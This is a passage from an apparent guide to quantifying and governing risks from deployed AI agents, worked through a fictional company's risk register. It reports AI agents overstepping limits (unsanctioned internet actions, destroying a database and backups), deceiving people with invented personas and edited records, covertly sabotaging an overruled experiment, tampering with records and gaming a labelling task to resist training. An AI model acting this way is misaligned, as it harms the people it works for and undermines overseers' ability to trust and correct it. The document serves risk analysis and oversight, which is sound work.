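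Incidents at other organisations rarely provide enough information to estimate a rate. The PocketOS deletion shows that a coding agent can destroy a database and its backups, but to estimate how likely that is, the lead would also need to know how many tasks similar agents finished safely.

Evidence should be ranked differently for a scenario like A1, in which an agent hides its changes. The logs will look clean, so experiments on concealment may be the best evidence available, even though they are weak.

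### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has taken the unusual step of publishing both a count of unsanctioned actions and the total number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test in July comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. It gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

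In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet outside the test's scope. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI hasn't found any real-world harm from the 19 actions.

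The raw rate is 10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 out of 122 runs, the interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. A count like AISI's wouldn't be very surprising if the true rate were anywhere in that range.

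Oakmere would be mistaken to apply the 8.2% rate to its coding agent's 40,000 tasks and expect about 3,280 tasks with unsanctioned actions a year. One reason is that the rate varied so much between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
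| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21%.

The runs also affected one another, whereas the Wilson formula assumes they are independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. The real uncertainty range is therefore wider than 4.5% to 14.4%.

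The tasks were unusual too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. It also hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, or told them not to trick people. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so these conditions are only part of the explanation.

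The conditions are more useful to Oakmere than the rate. Its coding agent also gets tasks that it can't finish with the permissions it has, such as fixing a fault in a service it can't open. The lead can list those tasks and have reviewers read them first, but must keep those reviews out of any random sample because they would probably make the agent look worse than it usually is.

### Simulations designed to find failures

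*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) supports Oakmere's scenario of covert changes to code. The study was designed to find failures, whereas AISI's agents misbehaved during a routine test. The researchers wrote scenarios set in fictional workplaces and had an automated auditor play the people and systems in them. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model, GPT-5.5, read each transcript and classified the result.

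In the sabotage scenario, the model under test has objected to an experiment and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in a total of 200 runs, but nine models interfered openly in between 5 and 13 of their 20 runs.

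Other scenarios gave very different results. When a company founder asked the agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to him, DeepSeek V4 tampered with them in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none. When the agent had reason to believe that its employer was misreporting a safety result, it leaked confidential information in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models.

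Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a rate. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 20 runs from 34% to 74%, and even 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues point out that these intervals don't account for errors by the model that classified the transcripts.

The larger problem is that the researchers kept adjusting the sabotage scenario while trying it on a few models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found a version in which it would commit sabotage. Some models' outputs also raised the possibility that the scenario was a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It made covert changes in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether the suspicion mattered. Suspicion of a test can also make a model look safer than it is.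 In an older blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

To use such a rate, Oakmere would need another number:

events in a year = tasks × chance that a task creates the situation × chance that the agent then acts

The experiments address only the last factor. If Oakmere's agent acted 55% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and one task in 10,000 put it in a comparable conflict, Oakmere would expect four such conflicts and about two covert changes a year. At one task in a million, it would expect one covert change in about 45 years. The lead has no evidence for either frequency of conflict, so entry A1 cites the experiments as a sign that covert changes are possible but leaves the experimental rates out of the calculation.

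### What 2,000 clean tasks can show

Oakmere can estimate how often its own agent takes unsanctioned actions by reviewing a sample of its work. The coding agent has done about 6,400 tasks since its current model version arrived on 3 August. The lead picks 2,000 of them at random. The review takes 333 hours at ten minutes per task, or about two weeks for four engineers. The engineers find no unsanctioned actions.

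That doesn't make the rate zero. If p is the chance that any one task contains an unsanctioned action, the chance of 2,000 clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^2000. The lead looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the shortcut works for any large sample with no events. At a rate of 0.15%, the agent would take unsanctioned actions in 60 of its 40,000 tasks a year. This is an upper bound, because higher rates are hard to reconcile with the sample.

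People tend to read an upper bound as a forecast, so the lead records a central estimate beside it. If the lead considered every rate equally likely before the review, the average rate after 2,000 clean tasks would be 1 ÷ 2,002, or about 20 actions a year. The estimate would be lower if the lead already had good reason to think the agent was safe.

Both figures depend on the sample being random and recent. If engineers had read only the tasks that interested them, the formula wouldn't apply. If half of the 2,000 tasks had come from the previous model version, only 1,000 would count and the bound would double to 120 a year.

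The bound also assumes that the engineers would recognise any unsanctioned action. If they catch only half, reviewing 2,000 tasks provides as much evidence as reviewing 1,000 with perfect detection, and the bound is again 0.3%, or 120 a year. The lead can estimate the catch rate by planting harmful changes among copies of real tasks. If the engineers find 10 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and at 30% the bound would be 200 a year.

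An engineer has to invent the planted changes in an afternoon, and a misaligned agent might hide its own changes much better. If reviewers would notice only 1 in 100 of the agent's changes, the review is equivalent to reliably checking about 20 tasks. The bound is then roughly 15%, or 6,000 a year, which is almost useless to Oakmere. The sample is therefore good evidence about mistakes and clumsy shortcuts but very poor evidence about skilful concealment.

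Using a model as the reviewer would be cheaper, but its catch rate may depend on what it has read about how its answers will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that the opposite label would do so, the figure fell to 16.7%. Stricter definitions cut the errors in the first case to 6.7%, but largely because the model usually stopped giving a usable label. The researchers had picked topics that Claude models often treat as morally important, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary code review. But a lead who tests an AI reviewer should give it exactly the instructions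 it will have in the real review.

### From actions to dollars

Many unsanctioned actions would cost little. For example, an agent might open a folder without authorisation and do nothing with the contents. Oakmere's lead assumes that 1 in 100 unsanctioned actions causes a serious loss, and that a serious loss comes to $200,000: $50,000 for outside investigators, $30,000 for emergency repairs, $40,000 for legal advice and notices to customers, and $80,000 in lost business.

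At the upper bound, the calculation is short:

- 60 unsanctioned actions × 1/100 = 0.6 damaging events a year
- 0.6 × $200,000 = $120,000 a year

If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. With the central figure of 20 actions, Oakmere would expect 0.2 damaging events and a loss of $40,000 a year. If the reviewers catch only half of the unsanctioned actions they read, the upper figures rise to 1.2 events and a loss of $240,000 a year, with a 70% chance of at least one event.

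Only the first of the three numbers behind the $120,000 comes from a measurement. The 1 in 100 is a judgement, and the estimated loss changes in direct proportion to it, so at 1 in 10 the yearly loss would be up to $1.2 million. AISI's 19 actions without any known harm can't confirm that figure, because even 19 independent cases would be consistent with a rate as high as about 15%. Oakmere could improve the estimate by recording, for each unsanctioned action it finds, what would have happened if nobody had stopped it.

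The $120,000 covers every damaging unsanctioned action by the coding agent, so entries A1 to A6 share it. The lead puts it in the agent's record and links the six entries to it, because entering it six times would inflate the total to $720,000.

The size of a loss can also depend on how long it continues. In A8, a criminal could collect payments for up to a week before anyone noticed. At $480,000 a day for five working days, the maximum loss is $2.4 million. A criminal who wanted to stay unnoticed would more likely send a few plausible invoices, perhaps three at $8,000, for a loss of $24,000. Oakmere records both figures because a single figure between them would not be accurate for either case.

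### When copies fail together

The 45% figure assumes that damaging events occur independently. But the coding agent uses the same model for every task, so a bad update or a malicious instruction in a popular software library could affect many tasks at once. If Oakmere instead faced a 1% chance each year of one shared fault that caused 60 damaging events, the mean would still be 0.6 events a year.

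| | Separate failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean damaging events a year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean loss a year | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance of a year without any | 55% | 99% |
| Loss in a bad year | $600,000 (three events) | $12 million (60 events) |
| Chance of a year at least that bad | 2.3% | 1% |

A register with a single exposure column would rank these two risks equally. Oakmere could probably absorb the first, but a $12 million loss would seriously threaten a company of 400 people.

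Past experience doesn't help much either. If failures were independent and averaged 0.6 a year, ten years without a damaging event would happen only about one time in 400, so a clean decade would be strong evidence that the rate was lower. With the shared fault, ten clean years would happen 90% of the time, so a company would learn hardly anything from them about the risk of everything failing together.

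The true figures probably lie between the two columns. AISI's agents are a small real example of linked failures, since one agent's leftover accounts made the next agent's misconduct easier. The $12 million is also rough, because sixty events with one cause might need only one investigation, which would lower the total, or might drive away enough customers to raise it. The lead records the mean loss next to the loss in a bad year, along with the chance of a bad year.

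### How Anthropic divides up the risk

AI companies face a harder version of the same problem, because the harms they worry about most have never happened. Mowshowitz goes through the argument in Anthropic's August Risk Report claim by claim. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the catastrophic harm it expects after its safeguards have done their work, and it splits the risk into three terms:

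risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think that it exists. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The two unknown terms cover only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways. Each term is then a product:

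chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

| Term | Anthropic's position | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Anthropic may be too confident that the bad behaviour it has seen only serves the task |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely; safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work | If it stayed unknown, monitoring has already failed, so safeguards probably would too |
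| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence; safeguards would probably work | The triggering condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it |

Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition, and he doubts that anyone can measure their inputs. Readers can still use them to identify which part of an assessment they disagree with. For example, someone might accept that pervasive misalignment is unlikely but reject the claim about safeguards.

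Most of the estimates also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities a model would need to work against its overseers unnoticed. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of that written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only on selected occasions. If the claim is true, a long period without signs of serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic accepts that if it is false, many of its other claims fail too.

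Multiplying the chance of severe misalignment by the share of harm that safeguards would let through can understate the risk, because wrongly believing that a model can't hide its misalignment lowers both estimates. Suppose clean tests and monitoring persuade a company that severe misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, and that safeguards would let through 10% of the harm. The product is 0.0001. If the model can hide its misalignment, the clean tests are weaker evidence, and the chance might be 1 in 100. The same ability would get it past the monitors, so perhaps 90% of the harm would get through. The product is then 0.009, which is 90 times higher.

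Oakmere's estimate has the same weakness. If its reviewers can't recognise a hidden change, the upper bound on likelihood is too low. It would also be wrong to assume, as in A1, that the change will be found within one working day if reviewers happen to pick it.

Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but expects it to become less true. He doubts some of the evidence because it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He also asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice misbehaviour when it found the break-ins among its 141,006 cybersecurity runs only through a retrospective review. Anthropic lists being wrong about covert capabilities among its concerns.

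Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August but added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The increase, which the company attributed to the recent cybersecurity incidents, therefore reflects doubt about the arguments more than a change in any one term. According to a review that one of Anthropic's models wrote for the report, senior people argued on both sides of the decision. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium".

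Assessors can reasonably raise an estimate because they doubt the method behind it. An assessor who learns that a containment control was missing for months should trust the remaining controls less, even if none of them has failed. But unless the assessor gives numbers, readers outside the organisation cannot tell how much the estimate went up.

Oakmere shouldn't copy the word "low" into its own register. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophes, and an agent could cost Oakmere $200,000 without changing that rating. The report also covers only the period up to 15 July, so even the higher rating is almost three months old.

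### Words, matrices and simulations

Verbal ratings are quick and easy for everyone in a meeting to follow, but they can convey little, as Anthropic's documents from 2026 show. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" but added that it was higher than for earlier models, because the rating alone couldn't show the increase. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card (a document describing the models and their test results) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because its summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low". In August, Anthropic deliberately chose the rating "low", and the change made the news.

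A risk matrix gives each risk a band for likelihood and a band for impact, which together determine its colour or score. NIST's SP 800-30, a guide to risk assessment, includes tables of this kind. A matrix is good enough to separate a stolen reception PC from a leak of every customer record. It is less useful for comparing similar risks, because it treats everything within a band as the same.

Suppose a matrix gives 2 points for a likelihood of 1% to 10%, 3 points for a likelihood of 10% to 50%, and 4 points for an impact of $1 million to $10 million.

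| | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 11% | $1.1 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $121,000 |
| Risk Y | 9% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $810,000 |

The matrix ranks X above Y, although Y's expected loss is almost seven times larger. Narrower bands would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The scores also can't be meaningfully added, so leaders can't use them to see how large ten moderate risks are in total.

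Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a published method for estimating security risk in money. It splits risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. The frequency is the number of threatening events multiplied by the chance that each becomes a loss. Oakmere's calculation already has this form, since it multiplies 60 actions by a 1 in 100 chance of loss and by $200,000 per loss. In a FAIR analysis, people usually give ranges instead of single figures. A simulation then picks a value from each range, works out the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

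For the coding agent, the lead first varies the number of unsanctioned actions across the range consistent with the 2,000 clean tasks, with a mean of 20, and keeps the other two figures fixed. About 83% of simulated years have no damaging event, 14% have one and 3% have more. The mean loss is still $40,000.

The lead is unsure of the 1 in 100 figure, so then treats 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 as equally likely. The chance of at least one damaging event rises from 17% to 28%, and the mean loss rises to $148,000. Losses now reach $1 million or more in about 4% of simulated years. The mean rises even though the middle value is still 1 in 100, because the 1 in 10 case adds far more to the average than the 1 in 1,000 case takes away.

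Critics of such methods object to false precision. A figure like $148,000 looks measured, even though one input was a guess spread over three values and another was a rough list of costs. People may trust it more than a rating of "moderate" and stop asking how it was estimated.

Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that people who write "moderate" are also guessing, but without stating a number. If the head of engineering thinks 1 in 100 is far too high, they can dispute that figure and see how much a different one would change the result. This argument is mostly right, provided that Oakmere rounds the result to "about $150,000", gives the range and marks which inputs were measured.

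Leaving a risk out of a simulation can do more damage. If the software draws each event separately, as simple models do, it will practically never produce a year with 60 damaging events, however many times it runs. The lead has to add the shared fault as a separate risk, with its 1% chance and $12 million loss. The 1% is a guess, and running more simulations won't improve it.

Oakmere has no range worth simulating for deliberate concealment. The likelihood field in A1 therefore contains a link to the coding agent's upper bound for changes that a reviewer could recognise, and "unknown" for changes that an agent has deliberately hidden. The impact is $200,000 in either case, and more if the opening stays in the product for a year.

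## Choosing responses, owners and limits

Oakmere has a rough idea of the losses its coding agent could cause and must now decide how to respond. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) sets out four responses. An organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, mitigate it by making it less likely or less harmful, transfer part of the loss to someone else, or accept it. Owners often combine responses, as a driver does by wearing a seat belt and buying insurance.

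The owner starts by comparing the exposure with the company's tolerance, because a risk within tolerance needs only monitoring. Oakmere therefore needs a tolerance before it can choose a response.

### One appetite statement and one limit

Quinn and colleagues give the example of a university that expects students to lose some laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data. Its tolerance lets up to 10% of the laptops go missing, provided that the university bans sensitive data from them. Oakmere's leaders write a similar pair:

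- **Appetite:** Oakmere will accept small, recoverable losses in return for faster work by agents. It has no appetite for a loss that would threaten the company.
- **Tolerance:** No single cause may carry a 1% or greater yearly chance of losing over $1 million.

Oakmere's tolerance applies to losses from a single cause, so it counts the 60 damaging events in the shared fault together, because one bad model update could cause them all. Each event would be well under the limit on its own, but together they would cost $12 million, and a 1% yearly chance of that loss breaks the tolerance. Unrelated mistakes that cost $200,000 each don't break it, although Oakmere still has to consider their total cost.

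Somebody could make the problem disappear by changing the guessed 1% to 0.9%. To prevent this, Oakmere also requires that the possible loss itself be no more than $1 million if nobody has measured the likelihood.

The payments agent fails this rule because a criminal could collect up to $2.4 million in the week before finance staff check the bank statement. Oakmere's invoices usually come to about $40,000 a day, so the lead sets a daily limit of $50,000. This caps the loss over five working days at $250,000, without anyone having to estimate how likely the fraud is.

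### Withdrawing a task

In NIST's example of risk avoidance, an outsider could corrupt a manufacturer's 3D printing through its control systems. A 37% chance of losing $1 million gives an exposure of $370,000, and the board bans any connection between those systems and other networks. The sample record lists no cost for the ban, but the manufacturer gives up benefits such as remote maintenance. A deployer that hands an agent's work back to people also gives up some benefits.

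A deployer can often withdraw one task and leave the agent running. Oakmere stops its payments agent from paying into any bank account that a person hasn't already approved. The agent can still process nearly every invoice, but new bank details hidden in an invoice can no longer redirect a payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so Oakmere would have to withdraw much more to follow their advice. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed. For example, a company that receives 50 invoices a year from one supplier could ask for a monthly bill, so that any agent would have fewer invoices to get wrong.

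The agencies have good reason to be cautious, because tests of agents are still unreliable. Until the tests improve, the agencies want organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company that hasn't yet given an agent important work can follow this advice without giving up much.

Many organisations have already gone further. The agencies acknowledge that agents support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers at IBM, describes one agent that handled bank transactions and another that answered credit card queries. If Oakmere withdrew its payments agent, it would need people to process 12,000 invoices a year, and people also pay fake invoices when they are tired.

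The agencies' guidance also includes safeguards for high-stakes actions, which implies that some agents will do more than low-risk work. The low-risk rule is therefore most useful as a default for new tasks. For existing work, the deployer should have to justify each higher-risk action separately. Matching an invoice to an order is low-risk, for example, but paying the invoice would need its own justification.

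### Approvals and stages

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. Their examples of such actions include resetting systems, opening outside network connections and deleting critical records. Oakmere uses only impact and reversibility, because its likelihood figures are the least reliable.

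| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | No approval; staff check a sample. Example: editing code in a test copy | No approval, but a limit on volume. Example: sending routine replies to customers |
| **High impact** | One person approves. Example: deploying a change to the product's layout | Two people approve. Example: deleting old backups |

The lead has to judge whether Oakmere could reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself. Engineers can undo a faulty deployment but not the disclosure of customer records (entry A1), so changes to the login system belong in the bottom right cell.

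The agencies suggest having several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions, and having a person agree as well on high-stakes ones. A deployer that tries this should use different models, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

The agencies also recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures. Oakmere's coding agent started with full autonomy, so the lead moves it back to a stage where it needs approval to deploy. It can move up again only after reviewers have checked 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and found no unsanctioned action. That would put the upper bound on the rate of unsanctioned actions at 0.1%, by the same calculation as for the 2,000 clean tasks. A new model version starts at the lower stage and handles only a tenth of the tasks for its first month.

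Expanding an agent's access in stages is better for catching mistakes than deliberate misbehaviour, because good behaviour with little access is only limited evidence of how the agent will behave with more. Oakmere therefore keeps the approvals in the bottom right cell even when an agent has a clean record.

### Whether approving deployments pays

Requiring a person to approve each of the coding agent's production deployments would cost Oakmere about $30,000 a year. The lead assumes that this would cut losses by 80%. Using the upper bound, the expected loss would fall from $120,000 to $24,000 a year. The saving of $96,000 would be more than the control costs.

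On the central estimate, the control only just pays for itself. It cuts the expected loss from $40,000 to $8,000, saving $32,000, and its most likely cost is $30,000. NIST suggests handling uncertain estimates by averaging the best, most likely and worst cases, with four times the weight on the most likely one. If approvals could cost anything from $20,000 to $60,000, the weighted average is (20,000 + 4 × 30,000 + 60,000) ÷ 6, or about $33,000, and the control loses a little money on the central estimate.

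The 80% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Losses that approvals prevent | Yearly saving minus cost, upper bound | Yearly saving minus cost, central estimate | Loss from the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $66,000 | $2,000 | $2.4 million |
| 50% | $30,000 | −$10,000 | $6 million |
| 20% | −$6,000 | −$22,000 | $9.6 million |

Approvals that staff give without checking the change might prevent less than 20% of the losses. At $60 an hour, $30,000 buys 500 hours of an engineer's time. The earlier review took ten minutes a task, so 500 hours is enough to read 3,000 of the agent's 40,000 tasks. Approvals can therefore prevent 80% of the losses only if the engineers spend most of their time on the few changes that could do serious harm. If they give every change the same quick look, they will probably miss most of the subtle problems.

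NIST recommends having a competent assessor confirm that controls work. Oakmere's lead can do this by adding harmful changes to the approval queue without telling the approvers, and blocking those changes from going live whatever the approvers decide. Suppose they reject 16 of 20, or 80%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Even at 58%, the control is worth its cost on the upper bound. The lead should repeat the test after a few months, because people pay more attention to a new task than to one they have done 500 times. The lead can also record how long each approval takes, because approvers who regularly approve large changes within 20 seconds are not reading them.

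The shared fault is harder to deal with. If approvers catch 80% of the bad changes, 12 of the 60 damaging events still happen and cost $2.4 million. The chance that the fault occurs is still 1%, so Oakmere is still outside its tolerance. Approvers might do better, because catching one bad change could lead them to stop the agent. They might also do worse if all 60 changes contain the same subtle flaw, because an engineer who misses it once may miss it every time.

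Oakmere also has to reduce the agent's access. It removes the agent's write access to the code for logins, customer records and payments, and engineers write that code themselves. Giving the agent a separate credential for each product wouldn't be enough, because one model would still be using all of them. The lead estimates that 40 of the 60 damaging events would have come from that code. Of the remaining 20, four get through approval, and the loss is $800,000.

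The result is within the limit only if approvals stop at least 75% of the events, and a test with 20 planted changes can't establish that. Starting each new model version on a tenth of the tasks gives more protection if a model update introduces the fault, but not if the fault comes from a malicious instruction in a popular software library.

Narrowing the agent's reach also changes the case for approvals. If the narrower reach also removes two-thirds of the ordinary losses, the upper bound falls to $40,000 a year without approvals. Approvals then save at most $32,000, so Oakmere needs them mainly to stay within its tolerance. A company that considered only the average saving might drop them.

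### Contracts and insurance

A deployer can transfer some losses to its vendor by contract. Oakmere could ask the support agent's vendor to pay for a data leak that the vendor causes. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000, a $200,000 leak still costs Oakmere $140,000. NIST points out that a company can't transfer the loss of customers' trust.

Insurance has a similar limit, and in 2026 it also became harder to tell which policy would cover a loss that an agent caused. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, which it defines to include systems that create code, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*.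 The exclusion is optional, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), so each company has to check its own policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file to use these exclusions.

Oakmere's losses would mostly be stolen money, leaked records and downtime, so its cyber policy matters more. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI and adding few exclusions. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) relayed Erin Kenneally's view that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about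 AI risk, so she has an interest in the subject. The two accounts may also describe different kinds of policy. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, said that liability insurers were excluding AI while leading cyber insurers were explicitly covering it.

Losses without an attacker are difficult for a deployer to insure. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as an intrusion, but an agent can delete a database using permissions the deployer gave it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the PocketOS deletion probably would not have triggered a typical cyber policy. Oakmere's entry A3, in which the coding agent deletes live data and backups, has the same problem. Entry A8 involves an outside criminal, so it is closer to what insurers expect.

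*One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM with four scenarios: payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. The report states that each scenario involves different insurance policies but doesn't specify which. Oakmere could easily pay for several policies and still have a gap in cover between them.

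Even a policy that covers AI may not pay much. Infosecurity Magazine warns that $5 million of cover can include as little as $500,000 for AI claims. With that limit, insurance would reduce the loss from the $12 million shared fault only to $11.5 million. It might pay nothing, because some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. For a single $200,000 event, the same policy could be well worth having.

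Oakmere's lead therefore sends the insurance broker short descriptions of A3, A8 and the shared fault, and asks for the insurer's written answer on each. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what limits its access, and which actions company policy forbids. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover and prices may increasingly depend on permissions, approvals and audit trails. A good register contains most of this information. It needs to be accurate, because an insurer may refuse a claim if the company described approvals that staff never carried out.

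### How developers rank the risks

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on the risks that agents pose to users. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product. They also drew a diagram of one risk, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls for each.

The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures in live use and 11 compliance with regulations. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. They also tended to put off risks that looked easy to fix, which may help explain why a problem like Oakmere's open sandbox can go unnoticed for a year even though it takes only a day to close.

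Controls competed with other work. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering effort involved, and 12 said that controls could make the agent perform worse. The most common way to make a product less agentic, described by 15 developers, was to restrict its adaptability, for example by replacing its own plans with fixed steps. Seven required people to confirm or revise the agent's actions. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers often make agents safer by making them less agentic. Oakmere does the same when it removes write access.

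The developers had doubts about their controls too. Thirteen said mature controls didn't exist yet. Seventeen worried about inconsistent controls, many of which used language models and could fail in the same ways as the agent.

The study can't show how common these attitudes are elsewhere. All 35 developers worked for IBM, described their own behaviour, and already had experience with risk, so other developers may well give it less attention. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews also worked for IBM at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues who didn't.

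The finding about ownership matters most for a register. Fifteen of the 35 participants said they had limited ownership of risks that came from parts other teams had built, or that they saw as someone else's responsibility. One developer's agent relied on another team's tool with a known vulnerability, and that team didn't consider fixing it a priority. A register can prevent this by naming one owner for the whole scenario, even if several teams have to do the work.

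### Who owns, who stops and who accepts

NIST describes the risk owner as someone who has the authority to make decisions about the risk and bears the loss if it happens. The owner may not be whoever runs the system. The vendor runs Oakmere's support agent, but Oakmere's head of customer support owns risk A9 because a leak would harm Oakmere's customers. The head of engineering owns risk A1 and can change the agent's permissions without asking another department.

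Stopping an agent should need less authority than owning its risks. At Oakmere, anyone on the duty rota can stop an agent without permission, and nobody will blame them if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. An hour's pause delays about 20 coding tasks, while one damaging event costs $200,000. The duty engineer can also remove the agent's recent changes from production. Restarting the agent requires both its owner and the security lead. The agencies recommend automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly, which would help when the engineer is asleep.

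The head of engineering shouldn't be able to accept A1 alone. Engineering gets faster releases from the agent, but if the agent leaks customer records, much of the harm falls on customers, support staff and the rest of the company. Even an honest head of engineering could therefore underestimate the risk. NIST notes that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders didn't know that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

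An outsider might make worse decisions, though. Someone in the legal department, for example, might refuse every risk because they gain nothing from the agent, or might sign whatever the engineers recommend because the details are too technical. Oakmere therefore has the owner propose a response. If the risk could cost over $1 million, the chief executive decides, because they answer for both the revenue and the losses. For smaller risks, a director from another department signs with the owner.

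The rule for escalating a risk has to use the possible loss rather than the exposure, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. NIST gives the example of a company that sends any risk with over $1 million of exposure to a more senior manager. The shared fault has a 1% chance of causing a $12 million loss, so its exposure is $120,000, and under that company's rule the decision would stay with the head of engineering.

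Companies don't have the authority to accept every risk. NIST gives the example of a manager who judges it low-risk to keep customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop, although the law forbids this.

A signed acceptance should state the remaining loss, the reason for accepting it, the assumptions behind it and an end date. Oakmere's chief executive accepts the remaining $800,000 loss from the shared fault until 25 March 2027, when the evidence expires. The acceptance ends earlier if the model changes or a test shows that approvals stop fewer than 75% of harmful changes. If nobody renews it, the agent loses its permission to deploy.

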